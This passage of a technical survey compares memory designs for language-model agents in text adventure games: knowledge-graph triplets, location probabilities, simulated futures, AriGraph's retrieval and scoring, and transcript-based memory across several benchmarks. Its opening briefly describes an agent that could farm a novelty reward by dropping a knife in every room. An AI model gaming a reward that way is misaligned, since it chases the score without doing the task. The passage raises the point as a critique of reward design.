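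Rewarding new triplets can mislead the agent even when the triplets are true. If it carries the knife from room to room and drops it in each, it earns a reward for "knife, in, bedroom", "knife, in, pantry" and so on without learning anything useful. The problem would be worse in a language-model agent that words its triplets freely, because "knife, lies on, table" would count as new even if the graph already contained "knife, on, table".

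The scores show no clear effect of extraction errors. Deephome, the game with the least accurate extraction, is the only one on which the graph reward lowered the score. But Ztuu has the second least accurate extraction and had the largest relative gain. Ammanabrolu and colleagues did not test the effect directly by adding false triplets and measuring how the score changes.

### Probabilities for unseen objects

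An agent can store a probability for every place an object might be, instead of only known locations. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a memory for ALFWorld's household tasks in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*. When the agent finds an object in a container, the software sets that container's probability to 1. When the agent searches a container and the object isn't there, the software sets its probability to 0 and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.

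Suppose an apple could be in any of five containers, with the probabilities in the first column of numbers. The agent opens the fridge and then the cabinet, and neither contains the apple.

| Container | At the start | After the fridge | After the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Cabinet | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drawer | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Microwave | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Garbage can | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

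Once the fridge is ruled out, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.6, so the software divides each by 0.6. The cabinet's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5. An agent that always searches the most likely container next needs 2.2 searches on average, compared with 3 for an agent that searches in random order.

This is the exact belief update from the definition of a partially observable game, applied to one object at a time. It is feasible because the software stores each object's location probabilities separately, so twenty objects with ten possible places each need only 200 numbers instead of 10²⁰. However, the memory can't represent connections between objects, such as a knife and fork that are always in the same drawer.

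The probabilities also resolve part of the ambiguity of absence, because an unsearched container has a positive probability and a searched one has a probability of 0. But this rule assumes that the agent never overlooks an object. If extraction misses the apple in the fridge, the fridge drops to 0 and the agent searches everywhere else. A more careful rule would account for the error rate. If extraction misses an object 20% of the time, the fridge's 0.4 shrinks only to 0.08. Rescaling gives the fridge 0.12 and the cabinet 0.44, so the agent would eventually check the fridge again. This hardly matters in ALFWorld, where the text is regular enough for fixed rules to parse. In a game where a thief moves objects, the probability of a searched container should also rise again over time.

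### Results of the belief-based memory

Kumar and colleagues let a language model query the memory for an object's location and get back a list of possible places, with the most likely first. They tested three models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 14 billion and Claude Sonnet 4.6) in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Some versions also had a checker that warned the agent about invalid actions.

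The memory and the checker together improved on the plain agent in every case, though the gains were small where the model was already strong. Sonnet solved nearly all the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks without help and became only slightly faster with it, but it improved substantially in BabyAI.

Two further experiments tried to isolate the effect of the probabilities. In the first, the memory kept all observed facts, but when the agent asked about an object it had not found, it was told only that nobody had observed the object yet. The full version did consistently better with both smaller models. In the second, the researchers changed ALFWorld so that objects appeared in some containers much more often than in others. With five containers, their formula would put the object in the most likely one about half the time. Agents given only the possible places eventually solved about as many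 tasks as agents also given the probabilities, but they needed more steps.

The experiment on observed facts doesn't show that the gain comes from representing uncertainty, because the version without probabilities also lacked a list of the containers where each type of object can appear. The starting probabilities were based on this list, which comes from ALFWorld's own code. In one task, the agent had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the list, Sonnet used up its 30 actions searching places including the fridge, shelves and drawers, some of which can never contain an egg in ALFWorld. With the list, it tried the more sensible places first and then found the egg. Giving the version without probabilities the same list would have separated the effect of the list from the effect of representing uncertainty. An agent in an unfamiliar game would have to guess the starting probabilities.

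### Simulating possible futures

Xu and Fekri's agent, NeSyFS, keeps plain triplets without probabilities and deals with uncertainty when it plans. Normally, a language model chooses the next action from the stored triplets, and a second prompt checks whether the action serves the task. If the check fails several times in a row, the agent starts a slower planning process:

1. It makes several copies of the current graph, called particles.
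2. For each copy, the language model chooses an action and predicts the game's reply. The software updates the copy as if the reply were real.
3. The language model judges whether the step made progress toward the goal. Copies that made progress receive a higher weight.
4. The software draws a new set of copies at random, favoring those with higher weights, and repeats the process for a fixed number of steps.
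5. The agent picks one of the remaining copies at random and carries out its first action.

Differences between the copies represent the agent's uncertainty. If the agent is looking for the apple, one copy might contain a fridge with an apple in it and another a fridge with only milk. With GPT-5, NeSyFS completed 93.6% of the ALFWorld tasks. ReAct, in which the model reasons in words before each action, completed 78.2%, and the best competing method, which plans by tree search at every step, completed 83.2%. NeSyFS differs from both in its graph, its check and its planner, so these figures don't show how much the simulated futures contribute.

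Simulation also represents uncertainty only indirectly. Kumar and colleagues point out that simulation may take many samples and still miss unlikely outcomes. If the apple is in the garbage can with probability 0.1, and five copies each sample a location independently, the chance that none of them places it there is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The language model's predictions may vary even less than independent samples, since the model associates apples with fridges.

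The weights can also make the plan too optimistic. If the agent opens a drawer in two copies and finds the apple in only one, that copy is likely to survive because it made progress, while the other is likely to disappear. The procedure therefore favors lucky predictions as well as good actions. Weighting each predicted outcome by its probability would reduce this bias, and Kumar and colleagues' memory could do this for object locations.

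## Retrieving triplets for a language model

A language-model agent with a graph, such as Xu and Fekri's, can use only the triplets that its software puts into the prompt. The whole graph of an average cooking game fits into the prompt, but the graphs of larger games do not. Anokhin and colleagues tested their agent on a treasure hunt with 36 rooms and extra items in every room, and the agent also stores information from the notes and recipes it reads. An agent with a graph this large has to select the few relevant triplets at each step.

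Cost and overlooked facts are bigger obstacles to keeping an agent's whole history in the prompt than the limit on prompt size. The model must reread the whole prompt at every step, which costs money, and it may overlook facts in the middle of a long input, as Gerrits suspects happened with Zork's mailbox. Anokhin and colleagues used an early 2024 GPT-4 model that accepts 128,000 tokens, and an agent that kept its whole history in the prompt had reached only 14,000 tokens by step 150. *Graph-based Agent Memory* adds that an external store can keep growing after the prompt is full.

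### One step of the Ariadne agent

Ariadne is the agent that Anokhin and colleagues built around AriGraph. Suppose Ariadne is playing in the example house. It has read in a cookbook that it must slice a potato, and it has just walked from the kitchen into the pantry. One step then goes as follows:

1. The game prints "You are in the pantry. You see a potato."
2. The language model extracts triplets such as "potato, is in, pantry", and a second call finds old triplets that the new ones replace. The software updates the graph. It also saves the printed text in full and links it to every triplet that came from it.
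3. The software searches the graph for relevant triplets, then follows their links back to old texts.
4. The model writes or revises a plan, which is a list of sub-goals with a reason for each. Its prompt contains the main goal, the latest observations and commands, the retrieved triplets and old texts, the previous plan and, if the plan involves finding something, the unexplored exits.
5. Another call receives the same material with the new plan and a list of possible commands. The model gives a reason and picks one, such as "take potato".

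The triplets are the agent's semantic memory, and the saved texts are its episodic memory. A step takes five calls to the model, including the check for whether the plan requires exploration.

Anokhin and colleagues separate planning from acting so that each language-model call handles one task. They instruct the planner to keep unfinished sub-goals word for word and to record progress only in the reasons given for sub-goals. The planner must also state its current emotion and its cause.

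### Searching by similarity and by links

The search for triplets starts from a query, which is a short piece of text. A neural network called Contriever turns the query and every stored triplet into embeddings, and the software measures the similarity of two embeddings by their dot product. Two settings control the search, the width w and the depth d:

1. The software retrieves the w triplets most similar to the query.
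2. The subject and object of each retrieved triplet become new queries.
3. The software repeats this for d rounds in total and returns everything it found.

Suppose the query is "slice the potato", w is 2, and the graph contains the six triplets in the table below along with some about other things. Contriever determines which triplets count as most similar, so the results here are only plausible guesses.

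| Round | Queries | Triplets found for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slice the potato | potato, to be, sliced; potato, is in, pantry |
| 2 | potato; sliced; pantry | knife, used for, slicing; pantry, south of, kitchen |
| 3 | knife; slicing; kitchen | knife, is on, table; table, is in, kitchen |

With a depth of 2, the prompt would include the fact that a knife is used for slicing but not the knife's location, which a depth of 3 would add. The search reaches the knife in round 2 because "sliced" and "slicing" have similar embeddings, although no edge joins the two nodes. If the agent had never stored "knife, used for, slicing", the search would need a fourth round to reach the knife through the kitchen and the table.

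Only the first round uses the original query. Later rounds search for the names of nodes, without taking the task into account. If the graph has twenty triplets about the kitchen, the search returns the two that most resemble the word "kitchen", whether or not they relate to potatoes. A greater width reduces this problem but lengthens the prompt. Each lookup produces up to 2w new queries, so a search with w = 5 and d = 3 runs up to 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 lookups and returns up to 555 triplets. The real number is lower because many lookups find the same triplets.

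Similarity also does not depend on time, so the search is as likely to return an outdated location as the current one.

### Scoring old observations

The software then ranks the saved texts by how many of the retrieved triplets came from each. The score of a text is

score = (n / N) · log₂ N,

where N is the number of triplets that the model extracted from the text and n is the number of those that the search has just retrieved. (If N is 0, the software uses 1 instead.) The k texts with the highest scores go into the prompt.

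| Triplets from the text (N) | Of these, retrieved (n) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3/8 · 3 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/2 · 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/1 · 0 | 0 |

The fraction n/N measures how much of the text is relevant. On its own, it would rank a text with two triplets, both relevant, far ahead of a long description with three relevant triplets out of eight. The logarithm corrects this by favoring texts with more information. Anokhin and colleagues deliberately give texts with a single triplet a score of 0, because such a text probably contains nothing beyond that triplet.

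Even with the correction, a text with more triplets can score lower. With two retrieved triplets, the score is 1 for a text with four triplets, 0.75 for one with eight and 0.5 for one with sixteen. A long room description that mentions the potato in passing therefore ranks below a short note about it, which seems right for a recipe.

### How extraction errors hide a text

The agent can retrieve an old text only through its triplets, so an extraction error can prevent it from retrieving the text that would have corrected the error. Suppose the cookbook reads "Slice the potato, then fry it." A correct extraction gives "potato, to be, sliced" and "potato, to be, fried". When the search retrieves both, the text scores 1 and has a good chance of entering the prompt.

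If the model misses the second triplet, N falls to 1 and the score to 0. The agent's graph then includes the instruction to slice the potato but not the one to fry it, and the sentence containing the missing instruction ranks last. The rule for single triplets fails here because it assumes that extraction is complete.

A badly worded triplet does less damage than a missing one. If the model stores "vegetable, to be, fried", a search for the potato may retrieve only the other triplet, and the text scores 1/2 · 1 = 0.5. A kitchen description that scores 1.125 could then take its place in the prompt. A useless extra triplet can help. If the model had extracted no triplet about the frying but had added "cookbook, contains, text", N would be 2 and the score would again be 0.5 instead of 0.

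The prompt also includes the most recent observations, so a missed fact remains visible for a few steps. The omission becomes a problem later, when the agent is several rooms away from the cookbook and the fact is no longer in the prompt.

### Results in three kinds of game

Anokhin and colleagues built three types of TextWorld game. In Treasure Hunt, each locker contains a key and a note about where to go next, and the last locker holds the treasure. The basic version has 12 rooms and four keys, the hard one 16 rooms and five keys, and the hardest 36 rooms and seven keys. In Cooking, the agent follows a recipe, with three ingredients and 9 rooms in the basic version and four ingredients and 12 rooms in the hard one. In Cleaning, it has to return 11 misplaced items to their proper rooms, and loses a point for disturbing an item that is already in the right place. The agent has 60 steps in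 Cooking and 150 in the other games.

They compared AriGraph with five other memories, using the same planner and action prompts for all:

- Full history keeps every observation and command in the prompt.
- Summary has the model rewrite a short account of the game at each step.
- Text retrieval searches past observations for those most similar to the current observation and plan.
- Simulacra, a design from a simulation of human behavior, ranks memories by recency, importance and relevance, and adds the model's reflections on them.
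- Reflexion adds notes from earlier failed attempts at the same game to text retrieval.

A score of 1 means the agent completed the game. Each agent's score is the average of its best three runs out of five, and a dash means the paper lists no score.

| Memory or player | Cooking | Cooking, hard | Treasure Hunt | Treasure Hunt, hard | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AriGraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
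| AriGraph without old texts | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| AriGraph without the list of exits | 0.87 | – | 0.87 | – | 0.76 |
| AriGraph with Llama 3 (70B) | 0.67 | – | 0.47 | – | 0.50 |
| Reflexion | 1.00 | – | 0.93 | – | 0.27 |
| Simulacra | 0.30 | – | 0.40 | – | 0.70 |
| Text retrieval | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Summary | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Full history | 0.18 | – | 0.47 | – | 0.05 |
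| Best three human plays | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Average human player | 0.32 | – | 0.96 | – | 0.59 |

AriGraph also completed the hardest Treasure Hunt and scored 0.65 on the hardest Cooking game, which adds closed doors and inventory management. In the hard Treasure Hunt, an agent earns one point for each key and one for finishing, for a maximum of six. The summary and text-retrieval agents scored 0.17, or one point out of six, so they seem to have found only the key in the first room.

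Reflexion came closest on two of the games, but it had already played them and could use what it had learned about the house. In Cleaning, it did worse than plain text retrieval. Llama 3 did much worse than GPT-4 with the same memory design. The model both builds the graph and plays the game, so the scores don't show which task caused the drop.

The human players were volunteers who played only the basic versions. Their average in Cooking was low because a single wrong preparation ends the game. The best three human plays come from the whole group, so they are a stricter standard than an agent's best three runs out of five.

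### Old texts in Cooking and Cleaning

Removing the old texts lowered AriGraph's score from 1.00 to 0.64 on the basic Cooking game and from 1.00 to 0.45 on the hard one. In Cleaning, removing them raised the score from 0.79 to 0.92, about three of the 22 points in each run. Anokhin and colleagues explain that the agent uses the old texts to recall the recipe in Cooking, while in Cleaning it mainly has to filter out old locations.

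A recipe stays true for the whole game, and every detail of it matters. If the triplets omit how to cook one ingredient, the original text can supply it. In Cleaning, however, the agent changes the house. If it moves a toothbrush from the dining room to the bathroom, the replacement step can delete "toothbrush, is in, dining room", but the saved description of the dining room still mentions a toothbrush. When the agent next searches for the toothbrush, that description may put the old location back in the prompt. The agent with the full history, whose prompt contains every outdated description, scored only 0.05 in Cleaning.

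The links between texts and triplets could reduce this problem. The software can identify which triplets came from each text and which of them it has since deleted, so it could add a warning such as "the toothbrush is no longer here". Anokhin and colleagues did not try this.

### Comparison with reinforcement-learning agents

Anokhin and colleagues also ran Ariadne on a version of the four-level cooking games that Adhikari and colleagues used to test GATA. Ariadne scored higher on all four levels than the best published results of GATA and two later agents, LTL-GATA and EXPLORER, with the largest gains on the harder levels. GPT-4 with its full history solved only levels 1 and 2.

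The games were not identical. The language-model agents received the rules for which appliance to use for grilling, roasting and frying in their first observation, because agents could not guess them and a mistake loses the game. The reinforcement-learning agents had to learn these rules in training. Ariadne also played only three games per level, while Adhikari and colleagues tested on 20.

Part of Ariadne's lead comes from its language model rather than its graph. Adhikari and colleagues' agents probably lost many points on levels 1 and 2 because they never learned to open the cookbook. Language models learn from ordinary text that cookbooks contain recipes, and GPT-4 solved these levels without a graph. On levels 3 and 4, which test memory better because they have several rooms, the agent with the graph outperformed the one with the full history.

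### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player descends through randomly generated levels. Anokhin and colleagues started from NetPlay, a language-model agent that receives a text description of everything known about the current level. They limited this text to the current room or corridor and tested whether the graph could make up for the missing information. All the agents used GPT-4o and played three runs. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

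| Agent | What it sees | Score | Dungeon levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetPlay | current room | 342 ± 109 | 3.7 ± 1.2 |
| Ariadne, with graph | current room | 593 ± 203 | 6.3 ± 2.3 |
| NetPlay | whole explored level | 675 ± 130 | 7.3 ± 1.2 |

The graph closed about three quarters of the gap between the room view and the level view. The level view is a useful comparison because it serves as a nearly perfect memory, which shows how much there was to gain. But three runs are very few for a game with so much chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a t-test on the difference between the room view's 342 and the graph's 593 gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the result is only suggestive. The remaining gap of 82 points could also be due to chance.

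### Token use

In the TextWorld games, Ariadne used about 6,000 tokens of input and 500 of output per step. Text retrieval used 4,000 tokens of input, summary 3,800 and Simulacra 7,500. Full history reached 14,000 at step 150. If its prompts grew evenly from almost nothing, they would average about 7,000 tokens over 150 steps, slightly more than Ariadne's. In a Cooking game of 60 steps, they would never exceed 5,600, so full history would use fewer tokens than Ariadne. The graph therefore saves tokens over full history only in long games, and its advantage in Cooking is a higher score.

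### The best three of five runs

Averaging only an agent's best three runs out of five inflates its score. Suppose an agent completes a game, scoring 1, in 60% of its runs and scores 0 in the rest. Its true average is 0.60, but its expected score under this method is 0.86. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its runs would be expected to score 0.33, so the method widens the gap between the two agents from 0.40 to 0.53. AriGraph could have failed two of its five runs on any game where it scored 1.00.

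Anokhin and colleagues used the same method for all the memories, so it is unlikely to have changed their ranking where the gaps are large, as in the hard games, but it makes smaller differences hard to judge. For example, removing the list of exits lowered the Treasure Hunt score from 1.00 to 0.87, a loss of two points over three runs. Including the two discarded runs could have reversed the difference.

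### Why the graph's accuracy is unknown

Anokhin and colleagues did not score their graph against the true one because its triplets are freely worded and because extra information can be useful. Free wording is a good reason not to match triplets word for word, but TextWorld's engine records the true state, so a person or a language model could have judged a few hundred sampled triplets true or false. The researchers could also have quizzed the agent about the house, as Liu and colleagues later did. The point about extra information affects only precision, so they could still have measured recall.

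Without such a measurement, we can't tell why Ariadne lost points in Cleaning. The model might have extracted a wrong location, kept an outdated one, or planned badly with a correct graph. The search might also have returned the wrong triplets, which the game experiments did not test separately either.

The closest thing to a test of the search is a side experiment on question answering. On 200 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages, GPT-4 with AriGraph gave exactly the right answer 45% of the time. GPT-4 scored the same when it read only the passages with the relevant facts, and 33.5% when it read all of them. But these texts never change, and Anokhin and colleagues replaced Contriever with a different network for this experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how the search handles stale facts or how well it works in the games.

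### Links to sources in later systems

Later memory systems keep AriGraph's links to the original text but use them differently. *PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores whole statements and procedures, and links each statement to the episode it came from. It retrieves mainly the statements and uses the episodes as evidence for checking them.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to check the record of a past run. Their system, WikiTrace, stores short lessons from past runs, such as how to complete a type of household task, with links to a summary and the full record of each run. The researchers tell the agent to open the record if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run. In another system's memory, one lesson wrongly said that an ALFWorld lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit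 lamp, which the record of the run behind it contradicted.

WikiTrace averaged 90.2 across eight sets of tasks, five of them in the text worlds ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and PlanCraft. An agent with the same lessons but no access to the records averaged 87.0. WikiTrace scored higher on all eight sets, so the small gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It also failed less often on tasks that the agent could solve without any memory (4.5% against 6.5%). In the text worlds, agents opened a record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

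Letting an agent open old texts on request might suit games like Cleaning better than AriGraph's approach, which gives Ariadne the k highest-scoring old texts at every step, whether or not it needs them. The agent would see outdated room descriptions less often, but it would need to notice when its triplets are incomplete. Lee and colleagues tested it on lessons that carry over between tasks, not facts about a changing house.

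Other systems provide more than one way to find a text. In *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), a language model labels each episode with a short summary phrase and a set of cues, such as the things and attributes the episode mentions. A cookbook page with the cues "potato", "recipe" and "frying" could be found through any of them, even if the model failed to extract one of the cooking steps as a fact.

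### Other ways to store and search the graph

*PersonalAI* extends AriGraph for personal assistants and compares several ways to store and search the graph. Besides triplets and original texts, it stores complete statements, each linked to all the things it mentions. Its extraction prompt gives the example "North exit from kitchen is blocked by door", which is better as one statement than as two because "north exit is blocked by door" is of no use without the kitchen.

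The researchers tested three search methods and their combinations:

- A\* finds the shortest paths between the things mentioned in a question and returns the triplets along them.
- WaterCircles spreads out from each of these things in widening circles and favors triplets where the circles meet.
- BeamSearch builds several paths from each starting point and keeps the ones most relevant to the question. Unlike AriGraph's search, it therefore takes the question into account at every step.

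The researchers ran 308 configurations on 100 questions each. Most of the best ones used BeamSearch, usually alone for small models and combined with WaterCircles for large ones. BeamSearch was also the slowest method, averaging 6.6 minutes per question, compared with 18 seconds for WaterCircles. They later found a database that was six times faster, but even a minute per search would add more than an hour and a half to a 100-step game.

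How useful the original texts were depended on the model. About 44% of the best configurations for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters excluded the original texts from the search, probably because long passages distracted these models. Only 7% of the best configurations for larger models did. This agrees with the gains that GPT-4 made from old texts in Cooking. The results don't support any conclusion about Cleaning, because the researchers had switched off the deletion of outdated facts.

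The study also found a more basic reason for missing triplets. The software sometimes could not parse the model's output, so the passage never entered the graph. This happened with 0.02% of passages for Qwen2.5 and 31% for DeepSeek V3, a much larger model. Counting the stored passages would reveal this failure, but a game score might not.

*PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) changed how a search starts and continues. The software matches each thing in a question to several nodes, by meaning and by shared keywords, so a search could start from both "grill" and "grilling". A language model also writes a search plan and revises it after each result. If a search about the potato shows that it needs slicing, the next search can be for a knife, whereas AriGraph would have to reach the knife by widening a single search.

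With the small model Qwen2.5 7B, the new version answered 64% of questions correctly, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 46% for the first version and 63% for HippoRAG 2, the best competing method. Its advantage was on questions that combine several facts. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of mostly simple questions, it scored 7 percentage points below HippoRAG 2. Allowing the model to revise its search plan raised accuracy by 18 points on average. But a plan can have up to eight steps, each with at least six calls to the model, so one full search could take about fifty calls. That would be impractical before every command in a game, but it might be practical when the agent makes a new plan.

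## Graph memory compared with plain text memory

Anokhin and colleagues' graph agent beat an agent with its whole history in the prompt, but both used an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Newer models can handle much longer inputs. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), models played for 500 steps with every earlier observation, thought and command still in the prompt. If a model can reread everything that happened, a graph may add little and may introduce errors.

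### Arguments for each memory

A transcript contains everything the game has printed, so no extraction step can lose a fact or misread it. The model can also reinterpret an old line when it learns something new. Suppose the agent in the example house starts by reading a note in the bedroom: "The cook never sleeps without her blade nearby." The agent hasn't seen the knife yet, so the extraction step may store nothing from the note. When the knife later disappears from the kitchen table, an agent with the transcript can reread the note and search the bedroom, but an agent with only triplets can't recover the clue if it wasn't stored.

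A graph's main advantage is that it stores the game's current state. A transcript may contain the knife's first location, the command that picked it up and the command that dropped it elsewhere, and the model has to work through all of them whenever it needs the knife. A graph agent works out the new location once, when the knife moves, and stores it. Software can also search the graph for a route, while a model with a transcript has to reconstruct the map from old descriptions and moves.

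A third argument for the graph is its shorter prompts, though prompt caching has weakened it. Suppose each step adds 200 tokens to the transcript. By step 500 the prompt has 100,000 tokens, and the model has processed about 25 million over the whole game. Ariadne, at a steady 6,000 tokens per step, would process 3 million. But each transcript prompt begins with the same text as the one before, so the provider can reuse most of its earlier computation. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the transcript costs as much as 2.6 million new tokens, slightly less than Ariadne's 3 million. A graph agent benefits less from caching because the retrieved triplets change from step to step.

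### Scores without a graph

TextQuests consists of 25 games by Infocom, the company that published Zork. Each turn, the model receives the full history, writes brief reasoning and types one command. It has no notepad, map or other tools, but it can return to any earlier point in the game. Phan and colleagues measure progress as the share of necessary milestones the model reaches. Each model plays every game twice, once with Infocom's official hint booklets in the prompt and once without.

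Without hints, GPT-5 made the most progress, at 37.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 33.9%. With hint booklets, they reached 70.0% and 68.0%. The booklets make the prompt longer and contain no record of what the agent has done, so they can't improve its memory of the game. GPT-5's 32-point gain therefore comes from better ideas about what to do, which a graph of rooms and objects wouldn't supply.

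Gerrits tested only Zork I, in 40 runs of up to 500 moves. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of 350 points, and the average was below 10% of the maximum. Neither a prompt based on the game's manual nor extended thinking made a difference. Runs ended when the player died, so the test was harsher than TextQuests, where the model can go back.

Newer models get much further. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 122 text-game tasks, including 54 Jericho games, with a three-sentence prompt and the plain history. Its results now include models from late 2026. The table shows average scores on the Jericho games as a percentage of the maximum, next to the score from following Jericho's walkthroughs for the same number of steps.

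| Steps | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 58.2 |
| 500 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 95.8 |

For comparison, the graph agent KG-A2C averaged 10.8% on 28 Jericho games. It had to learn each game from scratch, so the difference doesn't show that its graph was useless. But a strong model with only a transcript now earns two thirds of the points in games where the graph agents of 2020 made little progress.

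### Mistakes about the state of the game

The models' mistakes suggest what a graph could still contribute. In TextQuests, prompts can exceed 100,000 tokens, and as they grow, models more often act as if they have picked up an item when they haven't, or walk in circles. In *Zork I*, models gave the Studio as the place where they had dropped a matchbook, when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their transcript.

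A working graph memory would probably prevent these mistakes. The triplet "matchbook, in, Atlantis Room" is enough to answer the first question, and a route search over reversed links solves the second, since the links on the cliff can be reversed, unlike the one at Zork's trap door. A graph of rooms and objects would not stop an agent from repeating a failed command unless someone designed it to record failures.

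Phan and colleagues don't report how often such mistakes happen. Cui and colleagues do count some of them, by replaying each game and comparing every command with the true state. They look for three kinds of wrong reference, which the example house can illustrate:

- In a hallucination, the agent refers to something that never existed, such as a sword.
- In a stale reference, the thing no longer exists, such as an apple the agent has eaten.
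- In a scope violation, the thing is in a room the agent has left. An example is "take knife", typed in the pantry while the knife is on the kitchen table.

Counting repeated failed commands as well, GPT-6 Astra made 7.1 such mistakes per Jericho game in its first 100 steps, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 8.2. Removing them all would free only about seven commands in a hundred. That seems too few to explain the 33-point gap to the walkthrough, although one mistake can have lasting effects. The count also leaves out errors that never produce an impossible command, such as forgetting the potato in the pantry and never going back for it.

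In 29 of the 54 games, no run of GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score, and these games account for 76% of the remaining gap between its score and the walkthrough's. This suggests that the gap comes more from puzzles the model can't solve than from steadily losing track in every game. But forgetting an object could also stop the model's progress in a game, and Cui and colleagues have not separated the two causes.

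### Questions about the agent's own game

*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory directly. An agent plays a Jericho game for up to 200 steps, then a program generates about 80 questions from the log and computes the answers from the game's state. The questions cover details such as what the agent was carrying at a certain step or which of two events came first. Some are about things that never happened, and the correct response is that they have no answer.

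On 15 games, the researchers compared keeping a transcript in the prompt with using three external memories. Mem0 and LangMem extract and store important information, and A-MEM writes notes and links them into a network. In the table, the number before each slash is the published accuracy over all questions, and the number after it is the plain average of the accuracies on the six question types other than trick questions.

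| Memory | GPT-5.1 (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript in the prompt | 49.7 / 48.2 | 40.8 / 40.0 | 44.9 / 42.7 |
| A-MEM | 49.9 / 46.5 | 51.4 / 45.3 | 51.9 / 46.1 |
| LangMem | 48.8 / 41.9 | 49.0 / 41.6 | 42.2 / 36.6 |
| Mem0 | 36.3 / 26.8 | 35.2 / 24.3 | 41.4 / 29.3 |

A-MEM raises the two smaller models' overall accuracy by 7 to 11 points, but about half of this gain comes from trick questions. When a memory finds little, the model often replies that the question has no answer, which is correct only for trick questions. With GPT-5.1, Mem0 answered 92.1% of the trick questions correctly but only 8.7% of the questions that combine several facts. A-MEM's overall lead of 0.2 points with GPT-5.1 is not meaningful, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across random seeds.

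The results by question type fit the arguments for each kind of memory fairly well. On questions about a single fact, GPT-5.1 scored 76.7% with the transcript and 51.4% with A-MEM, which fits the claim that extraction loses details. On spatial questions, it scored 34.5% with the transcript, 46.0% with A-MEM and 48.1% with LangMem. But Qwen3-32B did slightly better on spatial questions with the transcript, so external memory does not consistently help with them.

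None of the three memories combines a graph of triplets with software that searches for routes. Each agent also answered questions about its own play, so the memories were tested on different games. When Li and colleagues had every method answer questions about one fixed game played by GPT-4.1, the transcript did relatively better and A-MEM and LangMem relatively worse. They argue that external memory works best on experience the agent has collected itself. Alternatively, some agents' games may have produced easier questions. Agents with A-MEM, for example, averaged 52.6% on runs that ended early and 47.5% on runs that reached the 200-step limit.

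Eleven people answered questions about their own games. They got 65.6% right when they could consult the same log as the transcript agent, and 23.2% from memory alone. GPT-5.1 got 49.7% right with all the text, so it has room to improve.

### Graph-informed planning on ALFWorld

*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) presents GiG, an agent that uses a graph. With the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, GiG completed 97% of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, while ReAct, which keeps its history in the prompt, completed 61%.

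GiG's graph effectively consists of triplets, such as "cheese1, on top of, table1". A rule-based program extracts them from the benchmark's consistently structured text. GiG adds new observations to the graph and gives the model the updated graph instead of a long history. A neural network also condenses the graph into an embedding at each step. If the embedding matches an earlier one, the software warns the model that it is in a loop.

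The full system can also retrieve moves from past successes and show the model the effects of each possible action. On ALFWorld, the researchers used neither, so the gain of 36 points over ReAct comes from the graph, the loop warnings and other differences in the prompt, whose effects they did not measure separately. In Robotouille, a cooking simulator, a version with loop warnings but without the two extra modules reached 90%, against 74% for ReAct. Software could give similar warnings without triplets by checking for repeated texts and commands.

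ReAct was also a weak baseline. With the other two models, it failed so often through syntax errors or repeated actions that Li and colleagues report no score for it. The table lists their ALFWorld results beside those from *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026), which also used 134 tasks. The two studies used different prompts and limits, so small differences in their results mean little.

| Agent | Memory | Language model | Tasks completed (%) |
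|---|---|---|---|
| GiG | graph | Qwen3-235B | 97 |
| ExpeL | lessons from earlier tasks | Qwen3-235B | 91 |
| ReCAP | tree of sub-goals | Qwen3-235B | 89 |
| ReAct | transcript | Qwen3-235B | 61 |
| ReAct | transcript | GPT-4o | 83 |
| ReAct | transcript | GPT-5.1 | 98.5 |
| MemPlan | triplets and a planning program | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 |

Without any graph, ReAct's success rate rose from 83% to 98.5% when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o. Cui and colleagues report that several models scored 100 on their twelve ALFWorld tasks with only a transcript. So ALFWorld can no longer show whether a graph helps the strongest models succeed. GiG completes about eight more of the 134 tasks than ExpeL, but only about three more with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

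A graph can still reduce the number of tokens and steps an agent uses. GiG's prompts averaged about 12,300 tokens per step, compared with 57,400 for ReAct. MemPlan took 6.9 steps per task, compared with 10.9 for ReAct with GPT-5.1, and used a third as many tokens.

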